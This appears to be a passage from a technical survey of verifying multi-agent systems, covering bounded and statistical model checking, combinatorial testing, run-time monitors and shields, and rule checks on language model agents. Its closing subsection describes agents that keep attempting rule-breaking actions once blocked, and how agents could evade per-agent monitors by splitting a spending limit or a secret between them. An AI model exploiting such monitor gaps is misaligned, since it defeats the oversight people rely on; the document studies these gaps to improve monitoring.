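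Their result is compatible with the successful forecasts of Baumann and Starnini, who questioned single agents in exactly the situations that would arise in the network. An agent that builds a whole program is in a different situation from one that builds an eighth of it on a manager's instructions. A better test would give a single agent the programmer's narrow assignment and the other agents' unfinished code. But the other agents might write any text, so nobody can measure the response to every possibility, as Baumann and Starnini did for the possible values of two numbers. For such teams, the most direct evidence comes from running the whole team many times on its intended task.

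## How much assurance do bounded checks and random tests give?

Running a team of agents many times shows how often it fails under the test conditions, but a failure that never occurred may still be possible. If the agents follow a written program, we can instead check every run up to a fixed number of steps.

### Every run up to k steps

*Bounded model checking* expresses a run of k steps as one logical formula, with a separate copy of the variables for each step. The formula requires the first state to be initial, each later state to follow from the one before, and at least one state to be bad. An SMT solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula. If it finds some, they describe a run that reaches a bad state. If none exist, no run of up to k steps reaches one.

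A bounded check limits only the number of steps. A variable in the formula can stand for any whole number, so one check can cover bids or groups of every size. In the system with two locks, we can leave the number of agents, n, open. The solver finds no fault for k = 1, but for k = 2 it finds one with n = 2.

With a single lock, the solver never finds a fault, so we need to know when to stop. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) defines a *completeness threshold* as a number k such that a property always holds if no counterexample has k or fewer steps. For a safety property, k is large enough if the system can reach every reachable state within k steps. With one lock, an agent must enter first, and the only possible next step is for it to leave. Every reachable state is therefore within one step of the start, and the check for k = 1 proves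 safety for any number of agents. For the two trains, k = 4 is enough, because the state in which both are away takes four steps to reach and no reachable state is further from the start.

Checking liveness requires longer runs, because a violation is a path that leads into a loop. The search has to go as far as the longest path without a repeated state, plus one step to close the loop. For the trains, the longest such path has seven steps and visits all eight states.

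Small thresholds also occur in real designs. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports thresholds of one to eight steps for published algorithms whose agents all move in rounds. The method treats the number of agents as an unknown, so a check of at most eight steps proves safety for groups of any size.

Usually, however, nobody knows the threshold. According to *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024), existing methods for finding it essentially compute all reachable states, which a bounded check is supposed to avoid. Checking up to the length of the longest path without a repeated state is always sufficient, but that length can be far greater than necessary. If 100 switches can change to any setting in a single step, every state is one step away, while the longest path without repetition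 has about 10³⁰ steps. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) adds that computing this length is NP-hard even from a full list of states. For agents with unlimited counters, no algorithm can compute a sufficient k in every case, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Engineers therefore often choose k according to how much time they have. The result is still a proof, but only up to k. The proof that the two aircraft in the earlier example stay apart for six seconds does not show that they stay apart in the seventh.

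### Vehicles that move continuously

Cars and drones are *hybrid* agents, meaning that their positions and speeds change continuously but they also sometimes switch between modes, such as cruising and changing lane. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks such agents up to a time limit, for a whole range of starting positions at once.

1. It starts with a box for each agent, which gives a range for its position, speed and direction.
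2. It computes new boxes that contain every state the agents could be in during the next short period.
3. If any state in the boxes allows an agent to change mode, it adds a branch for that change.
4. It checks the safety conditions on every branch and repeats until the time limit.

The tool lists only the combinations of modes that occur on some branch. For seven cars on parallel lanes, it explored 37 combinations and finished in 90 seconds on a laptop.

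The boxes are usually larger than the set of states that can occur, so an alarm may be false. Li and colleagues measured this with a line of vehicles that each brake when a vehicle ahead is within 18 metres. They compared Verse with JuliaReach, a slower tool that tracks how variables depend on one another. The true smallest gap lies between 11.5 and 12.9 metres.

| Vehicles | Gap that Verse guarantees | Time | Gap that JuliaReach guarantees | Time |
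|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1 m | 2 s | 11.9 m | 78 s |
| 3 | 7.7 m | 6 s | 11.9 m | 243 s |
| 4 | 4.3 m | 22 s | 12.0 m | 447 s |

The gap that Verse can guarantee shrinks by about 3.4 metres with each added vehicle. The boxes do not record that a vehicle brakes later because the one ahead did, much as bound propagation lost the connection between two units of a neural network. The uncertainty therefore builds up along the line. If the trend continued, the guaranteed gap for five vehicles would be about 0.8 metres. This is less than the 1 metre the safety condition requires, so Verse would report a danger that doesn't exist.

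The guarantee covers only the scenario as described. Three cars that were safe on straight lanes were unsafe on curved ones. The guarantee also assumes that sensor errors stay within a known limit, which Li and colleagues accept is a poor model of cameras that rely on machine learning. When the motion comes from a simulator instead of equations, one of the tool's methods estimates from sample runs how fast nearby paths move apart, so its boxes are only as trustworthy as that estimate.

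### How many random runs are enough

*Statistical model checking* simulates the system a finite number of times, rather than covering every run, and uses statistics to infer whether a property holds with the required probability (Legay and Delahaye, *Statistical Model Checking*, 2010).

Let p be the unknown probability that a run fails, and f the share of failures in n independent runs. We want f to be within ε of p, except with a small probability δ. The necessary number of runs follows from a short calculation:

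1. Count each failure as 1 and each success as 0, and let S be the sum. For f to exceed p by ε or more, S − np must be at least nε.
2. For any positive t, the probability of this is at most the average value of e^(t(S − np)) divided by e^(tnε). A quantity that is never negative can't often be much larger than its average.
3. Because the runs are independent, that average is a product of n equal factors, one per run. Each factor is at most e^(t²/8).
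4. The probability is therefore at most e^(nt²/8 − tnε). This is smallest for t = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).
5. The same bound applies to f falling short of p, so the total probability of a large error is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting this total to at most δ gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 and a confidence of 95 per cent (δ = 0.05), the number of runs, n, must be at least 18,445. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, instead recommend an exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee. Extra runs raise confidence much faster than they reduce error. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and about the same increase would reduce δ from 5 per cent to one in a million.

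The size of the input space doesn't appear in the formula. Each run counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, whether there are a thousand possible inputs or infinitely many. For the same reason, an opinion poll needs about as many people in a large country as in a small one. But the result is an average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in the tests. It doesn't identify which inputs cause failures or show that none do.

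If all n runs succeed, we can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate p. A system passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. We use 3/n as the limit because a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. After 18,445 successes, the limit is about 1 in 6,100. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million successes, and a system that runs ten million times a day could still fail ten times a day at that rate.

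Common software often gets such calculations wrong. The textbook formula for a confidence interval gives a width of zero when no run fails, as if the failure rate were certainly zero. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools and found that, of the ten that let users choose the error in advance, only two used a method that provably delivers the stated confidence. Several of the others keep adding runs until the interval looks narrow enough, which makes them more likely to stop on a misleading result.

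Choosing a system after seeing its test results causes a similar error. Suppose a developer runs n tests on each of 20 versions, all with a failure rate of 3/n. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, so the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. The remedies in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) are to test the chosen version again with new runs or to demand much higher confidence from each of the original tests.

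Unlimited time is also a problem. A run that hasn't failed after an hour may fail later, so we can count it as a success only if it has reached a point from which failure is impossible. Otherwise, the tests support only a claim about the first hour.

### When the tests don't match reality

The formulas assume that the runs are independent and that the system's inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Groups of agents can easily violate both assumptions.

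Random tests can miss a failure that an adversary can trigger deliberately. Suppose an agent fails only when a message consists of one particular sequence of ten words. If each test message is ten words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance that it matches is 1 in 10⁵⁰, so 3 million tests will almost certainly miss the failure. An attacker who knows the sequence can trigger it every time. Tests also can't catch the robot in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's proof, which breaks a rule only after the verifier has approved it.

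The population of agents can change without any ill intent. Suppose agents meet at random, and a transaction fails only if both agents are of a certain type. If 0.1 per cent of the agents in the tests are of this type, one transaction in a million fails. If their share later rises to 10 per cent, one in a hundred fails, although no agent's program has changed. Limiting the change can give some protection. If no kind of run becomes more than c times as likely as in the tests, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of c. In this example c is 10,000, which is far too large to help.

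Simulations can also miss behavior when a program doesn't specify which of several possible steps comes next. In their experiments, Budde and colleagues chose among such steps at random, with equal probability. In a test of the two trains that did the same, train 1 would practically never wait through 50 crossings, but a badly designed signal could make that happen every day.

Runs that influence one another give less information than the same number of independent runs. In the song-choice experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, 5,760 agents could see earlier choices in an unsorted list, but they belonged to only eight separate worlds. If a tester checked eight such worlds for harmful group choices and found none, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of such choices would be 31 per cent. Treating every agent as an independent test would wrongly lower that limit to 0.05 per cent.

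### Rare failures

Estimating a small probability takes even more runs than showing that it is below some limit, because the tester has to see a reasonable number of failures. *Importance sampling* makes failures more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for this. If a fair coin decides which train goes, train 1 waits through 20 crossings with probability 1 in 1,048,576. If we instead simulate a coin that favours train 2 nine times out of ten, train 1 waits through all 20 crossings in about 12 per cent of runs. We count each of these runs as (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or about 0.0000078, of a failure, because that is the ratio of its probability with the fair coin to its probability with the biased one. The average over all runs is then an unbiased estimate of the true probability. With a thousand runs, its typical error is 8 or 9 per cent of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 145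 million runs to be as accurate.

*Importance splitting* keeps the original probabilities but divides the path to a failure into stages. Train 1 waits through five crossings in one run out of 32. We can copy the runs that get this far, continue each copy for another five crossings, and repeat twice more. Multiplying the success rates of the four stages gives an estimate of (1/32)⁴, again 1 in 1,048,576.

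Both methods work well only if someone knows roughly how the failure happens. If the system can also fail in a way nobody thought of, the estimate will probably be too low, and the results may not show it. Both methods also still depend on the chosen distribution, so they don't help against an adversary or a changed population.

### Every pair of settings

*Combinatorial testing* is a systematic way to choose tests. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. If every failure depends on at most two inputs, the tests only need to include every pair of values for every two inputs. Any two inputs have 100 pairs of values, so this takes at least 100 tests. One tool does it in 180, because each test covers 190 pairs of values at once,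 one for each pair of inputs.

Three on-off switches show how this works. There are eight possible settings, but these four include every pair of positions for any two switches:

| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

The tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three switches are on.

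Covering all combinations of t inputs with v values each generally takes a number of tests proportional to vᵗ log k for k inputs. Adding inputs therefore requires few extra tests, but covering larger combinations requires many more. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of 34 switches, which have 17 billion settings but need only 33 tests to cover every combination of settings for any three switches. For the device with 20 inputs, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that covering all combinations of four inputs takes about 20,000 tests. The same number of random tests would miss about 14 per cent of those combinations. However, a systematic set of tests isn't a random sample, so the limit of 3/n doesn't apply to it.

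How much assurance these tests give depends on how many inputs, or *factors*, real failures involve. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei collected data from six systems. The table gives the percentage of failures that testers could trigger by setting at most the stated number of factors.

| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
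| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers had planted the faults in the collision avoidance program, while the other faults arose naturally. *Our Research Program*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute where much of this work took place, states that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved six or fewer factors. *How does combinatorial testing perform in the real world* compared combinatorial testing with in-house testers' work on five industrial systems and found the method effective, especially for faults involving several factors.

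This is good evidence that testing combinations of up to six factors finds most of the faults that people eventually notice. It is weaker evidence that no other faults exist, since a failure that requires ten particular values may never occur in a test or be reported. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the factors. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also looked at 7,685 conditions in aircraft software. Three quarters of them depended on a single variable, but one depended on 19. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing combinations of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", but says it isn't guaranteed to find every defect.

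The method is harder to apply to groups of agents. The number of agents, their types and the delay between messages can all be factors. But Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events. Messages from ten agents can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders. The six-factor pattern was also found in programs that people wrote as a series of conditions. A neural network adds up contributions from many inputs, so there is no comparable reason to expect its failures to depend on only a few.

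*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that before testing inputs with continuous values, testers must divide the values into a finite number of classes. Testers can divide bids into those above and below a reserve price, but nobody knows which classes to use for text. In the experiments by Shimao and colleagues, a tester would naturally have put all 20 versions of a question in one class, but the committees of language models often reached different decisions on them.

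## Can a system be checked while it runs?

Testers have to guess which inputs the agents will receive. *Run-time verification* instead checks the one run that actually takes place. A program called a *monitor* reads the events of the run as they happen and reports whether a given property holds. It doesn't have to go through the infinitely many other inputs the agents might have received. It also doesn't depend on how the agents work internally, so it can check a language model as easily as a ten-line program, but its verdicts apply only to the run it observes.

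### A monitor with three states

Suppose a group of agents handles invoices under the rule "no payment before approval". A monitor for this rule needs only three states:

| State | After an approval | After a payment | After any other event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | approved | violated | waiting | unknown |
| approved | approved | approved | approved | true |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | false |

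*Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines the three verdicts. "True" means that every possible continuation of the run satisfies the property, "false" means that every continuation violates it, and "unknown" covers all other cases. A verdict of true or false is therefore final. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes the states that give these two verdicts as traps, which the monitor never leaves once it enters them.

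This monitor accepts a thousand payments after a single approval. If every payment needs its own approval, the monitor can use a counter that goes up with each approval and down with each payment, and report a violation if a payment occurs when the counter is at zero. Counters with a test for zero made verification in advance undecidable, but here the counter needs only one addition or comparison per event, because the monitor follows one run instead of exploring all of them. The new monitor never returns "true", since later payments could always outnumber the approvals.

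*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses a method for more complicated rules. After each event, the monitor replaces the property with the condition that the rest of the run has to meet. The verdict is final once this condition is certain to hold or impossible to meet. Amjad and colleagues prove that the method gives exactly the right verdicts, as long as the monitor can recognise when a condition is certain or impossible. This can be hard, because the monitor can't always tell by checking each part of the condition separately. For example, "the lamp is on at some point, or it is off at some point" is certain to hold even before the first event, although neither half is settled yet.

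### What a monitor can settle

Whether a monitor can ever reach a final verdict depends on the property:

| Property | Can a monitor refute it? | Can a monitor confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| There are never two trains in the tunnel | yes | no |
| No payment before approval | yes | yes |
| Train 1 eventually crosses | no | yes |
| Every request is eventually answered | no | no |

By definition, a monitor can detect every violation of a safety property but no violation of a liveness property. It can confirm a liveness property that requires only one event, such as train 1 crossing. But for systems that never stop, liveness properties usually require something to happen repeatedly, such as the agents answering every request. At any moment, the agents might go on to answer every request, or they might receive one more and never answer it. The monitor's verdict is therefore always "unknown", and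 Amjad and colleagues conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for this property. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the similar example of a drone that must reach and leave its destination infinitely often.

For some properties, a monitor can reach a point after which it can never give a verdict. One example is the rule "either the second message is an approval, or status reports keep arriving for ever". If the second message is an approval, the rule is satisfied. If it is anything else, no later event can show whether the rule is satisfied. Researchers call such a beginning *ugly*, as opposed to *good* beginnings, which confirm a property, and *bad* ones, which refute it.

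When a finite run can't settle whether a property holds, a monitor can give a provisional verdict, but these verdicts can be arbitrary. Amjad and colleagues describe a flashing light that should come on infinitely often. A common scheme returns "presumably true" or "presumably false" depending only on whether the light was on at the last observation. Setting a deadline usually works better. "Every request is answered within ten steps" is a safety property, so a monitor can refute it once ten steps pass without an answer. However, an answer at step eleven then counts as a violation.

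### Detecting a violation and foreseeing it

The payment monitor raises the alarm after the money has gone. To prevent a violation, someone needs a warning early enough to act. Whether such a warning is possible depends on what the system can do next and how much of the system an observer can see.

*Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems* (Jéron, Marchand and colleagues, 2008) defines when an observer can foresee a pattern of events, such as two faults both occurring, in a finite system whose sensors miss some events. The observer knows the system's possible runs but not which one is under way. A pattern is *predictable* if there is a number n such that, in every run that completes the pattern, a warning is justified at some point before completion. A warning is justified if every run that fits the observations so far will have completed the pattern after n more observations.

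Here the observer lacks information, and the system may have several possible futures. In their study of predictability, Buss and colleagues instead asked how quickly one can compute a state that the rules already determine.

In one of the paper's examples, a machine can develop two hidden faults, and the pattern is that both have occurred. The sensors record only the signals b and c. Leaving out one hidden event that makes no difference, the machine has four possible runs:

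| What happens | What the sensors record |
|---|---|
| b, fault 2, fault 1, c, c, … | b, c, c, … |
| fault 1, b, fault 2, c, c, … | b, c, c, … |
| fault 1, b, c, fault 2, c, … | b, c, c, … |
| fault 1, c, c, … | c, c, … |

When the sensors record b, at most one fault has occurred, but both will occur if the machine keeps running. An operator can prevent the second fault by stopping the machine at this point. After b and c, both faults may have occurred, and after b, c and c, both must have.

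Jéron and colleagues then change the third run to "fault 1, b, c, b, b, …", in which fault 2 never happens. Seeing b no longer justifies a warning, because the machine may be in this harmless run. By the time the sensors record c, both faults may already have occurred. If the next signal is another c, both have occurred, and if it is b, only one has. The observer can always detect the pattern afterwards, but no analysis can always predict it without another sensor or a different machine.

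An algorithm can check in advance whether a pattern is predictable by searching for two runs with the same observations so far, where one could complete the pattern by the next observation and the other could still avoid it forever. If there is no such pair, the pattern is predictable. The search takes time quadratic in the size of the system multiplied by the size of the pattern. But for a group of agents, the size of the system is the number of global states and steps between them, which can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

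### Shields

Unlike a warning, a *shield* restricts what an agent can do. It either removes dangerous actions from the agent's options or replaces a dangerous action after the agent has chosen it. The filter that made a robot idle instead of breaking a rule was a simple shield, which worked because idling was always allowed. In general, a shield has to account for more than the next action, because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens.

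*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) uses a line of cars as an example. Each car drives at up to 20 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs up to 100 metres to stop. A car at full speed 90 metres behind a stationary one hasn't crashed yet, but it will if the other car stays where it is. A shield therefore has to keep the car out of this state too. The usual method searches backward from the crashes to find every state in which the car can't be sure of avoiding one. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the car in it.

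Computing a single shield for all cars quickly becomes impractical. For three cars, two of them controlled by agents, Brorholt and colleagues stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the largest permitted gap from 200 metres to 50, the single shield took 78 minutes to compute, while separate shields took three seconds.

But separate shields can fail even if each one is correct from its own agent's point of view. Suppose the two trains have no signal, and each has a shield that can't see what the other train is about to do. There are two obvious designs:

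- **Permit an action if it is safe for some choice by the other train.** Both shields then let their trains into the empty tunnel, and the trains crash. Brorholt and colleagues show the same failure with two agents that each control one bit, where only the state with both bits at 1 is unsafe.
- **Permit an action only if it is safe for every choice by the other train.** Neither train can ever enter. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of this type in which the best safe outcome requires exactly one agent to act, and the shields forbid it.

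Sometimes no separate shield exists. A car in the middle of the line can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and once a collision has stopped it, it can't keep the required distance from the car in front. Two shields that supervise the same agent can also contradict each other. If one covers the left half of a warehouse and the other the right half, the first may require a robot to leave while the second blocks it from entering, which leaves the robot no permitted action. The method in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) divides the work among several shields in this way and needs an extra step to make their decisions compatible.

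Contracts between the agents can solve these problems without communication at run time. Brorholt and colleagues put the cars in order from back to front. The last car's shield guarantees that this car never hits the one ahead, the next car's shield relies on this guarantee and gives one of its own, and so on. The cars are alike, so one shield, computed in 6.5 seconds, works for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. Adalat and colleagues don't need an order, because they check all the contracts together. In their example, agent 2 guarantees that it will never act, so agent 1 may act safely. Finding suitable guarantees is harder. Brorholt and colleagues call it an art, while Adalat and colleagues search a limited set of candidates.

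### Rules for language model agents

These shields require a finite model of what each action can lead to. Nobody has such a model for a language model agent that sends emails and edits databases, so developers instead write rules about the agent's actions and check each action against them before it takes effect. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), examines how well this works.

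The first difficulty is writing the rules in a formal language. Language models can translate instructions into one, but the translation may be wrong. The survey reports results for PDDL, a language that describes planning problems by their objects, starting state and goal. On a benchmark called Planetarium, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL, but only 24.8 per cent described the intended problem. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2 per cent. A monitor that enforces a wrong translation gives false assurance. For example, if each payment needs its own approval but the translation requires only one approval at the start, the monitor will return "true" even when the agents make later payments without approval.

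These percentages are from older models and, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, the benchmark covers only three planning domains. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six more recent models on goals written by video game testers, and all of them translated more than 92 per cent correctly. That task is easier because the models had to translate only the goal, not the whole problem. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on whole problems. Even with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, translations often passed every automatic check, including a review by another language model, but matched the reference version less reliably.

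Once there are rules, a monitor can enforce them or warn of violations. One system in the survey, ProbGuard, uses recorded runs to estimate how likely an agent is to break a rule later. In a study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent, and the agents still completed 80.4 per cent of their tasks. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. Unlike the guarantees of Jéron and colleagues, these warnings are based on estimates, which may be wrong in situations that the recorded runs didn't cover.

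Another study in the survey, *The Verifier Tax* (2026), tested agents that carry out transactions for customers. The checks blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. According to Dantas and colleagues, blocked agents often tried other actions that also broke the rules, until they got stuck. Blocking enforces a safety property, but finishing the task is a liveness property, which blocking alone can't ensure. Both models were small, though, and small models fail many such tasks even without checks, so blocking probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

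Checks can also improve results. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied an airline booking agent whose tools carried out any well-formed command, even if company policy forbade it. In 78 per cent of the failures they observed, the final records were wrong although no tool had reported an error. They added four short programs that compared each proposed change with the policy and the current records, and gave the agent a reason for each rejection. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repetition with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but nobody has repeated that test. One of the four checks produced nearly all of the improvement, while only 5 per cent of another check's rejections were correct. The checks added little in a retail task where the tools already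 refused forbidden changes.

The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't contradict each other. Whether blocking helps seems to depend on whether the agent can find a permitted way to finish. The survey describes one system that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. With this system, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its task completion rate rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

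All these figures are uncertain. Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims on a scale borrowed from medicine. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the PDDL percentages, ProbGuard's early warnings and the finding about blocked actions. The other two received a "moderate" rating.

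There is even less evidence about groups of agents. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compare, only one deals with interactions between agents, and only in part. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking each agent separately doesn't provide guarantees for the whole system. For example, if a group may spend at most $10,000 a day, two agents that spend $6,000 each can both pass separate checks even though their total exceeds the limit. And if one agent obtains an approval and another makes the payment, a monitor that covers only the second agent will raise a false alarm because it has no record of the approval.

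A monitor inside the payment system avoids both errors because every payment and approval passes through that system. It still has to receive the events in the right order, or it may treat a payment made after approval as one made before. For other rules, there may be no single place that all the relevant events pass through. For example, if two agents can reveal a secret by each publishing half of it on a different website, a monitor has to watch both sites and recognise that the halves belong together.
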